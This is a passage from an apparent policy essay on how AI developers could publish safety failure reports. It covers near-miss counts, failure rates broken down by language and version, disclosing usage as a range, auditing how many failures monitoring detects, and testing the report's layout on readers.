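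A's disaster was probably not a freak event. A similar danger arose at least 13 times, and 12 of those were near misses in which something outside the system prevented harm. Near-miss totals are a poor basis for comparing different systems, because a developer that looks harder will find more near misses. They are most useful for comparing one system with itself over time, if the definition and the monitoring stay the same.

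Sessions in languages other than English made up 5% of B's use but accounted for 40 of its 60 failures. For those users, B failed more than seven times as often as C, so someone choosing a system for them should reject B even though its overall failure rate is lower. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results, because if it compared 20 groups that did not really differ, about one would probably look unusual by chance. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a similar safeguard, in which manufacturers specify before a device is approved which measures they will use and which patient groups they will test.

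The last row keeps readers from treating missing evidence as good news. For example, if near misses were as common in A's unlogged sessions as in its logged ones, A would have had about 17 in total instead of 12.

### Usage figures and the cost of honesty

Developers may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. OpenAI gave this reason for withholding the number of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Publishing only the number of failures and the failure rate would still reveal usage, since 110 failures at 11 per million sessions means 10 million sessions.

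A developer can keep its exact number of sessions private by publishing a range. If B's and C's developers each reported between 8 and 12 million sessions, B's failure rate would be between 5 and 7.5 per million and C's between 9 and 14, so readers could still tell which was higher. They couldn't with a range of 5 to 20 million, because B's rate could be anywhere from 3 to 12 and C's from 5.5 to 22. An auditor or regulator could see the exact figures and confirm that the published range was correct. Medicines are only a partial precedent, because drug companies submit their reports to regulators and can mark them as confidential.

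A more serious objection is that published rates could discourage developers from looking for failures. Two systems might each have 100 failures in 10 million sessions, with one developer finding 90 of its system's failures and the other finding 30. The more careful developer would publish a rate three times as high, and customers might punish it for that.

The report should therefore say what share of failures the developer is likely to have found. An auditor could plant known failures in the logs and measure the share that the developer's monitoring catches. If it caught 90% for the first developer and 30% for the second, dividing each developer's reported failures by its share would give 90 / 0.9 and 30 / 0.3, or an estimated 100 failures each. Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, in which case these estimates would be too low. Even so, publishing the detection share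 would give developers some credit for looking. A regulator could also set a minimum share, so that a developer could not improve its standing by monitoring less.

Legal risk would remain. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which would address that risk more directly than any change to the report's format.

### Whether the format would change readers' minds

The earlier experiments on duration and on dividing an experience into parts give some reason to expect that a report's layout matters, although their participants were judging experiences rather than reports. Readers of a one-page safety report may still look for the most dramatic number and ignore the rest.

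Researchers could test the page by removing one row at a time. Removing the breakdown by version, for example, should lead more readers to assume that C is still failing at its old rate, and removing the breakdown by language should lead more to recommend B to users who don't speak English. If removing a row doesn't change readers' answers, the row is either redundant or too hard to understand, and the space would be better used for something else.

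The order of the rows needs its own test, because the page begins with the worst event, and that might influence how readers interpret everything below it. Half the readers could receive a version that begins with the total and puts the worst event near the bottom. If those readers were much less likely to name A as the system that did the most harm, the original order would be causing the distortion the page was meant to prevent.
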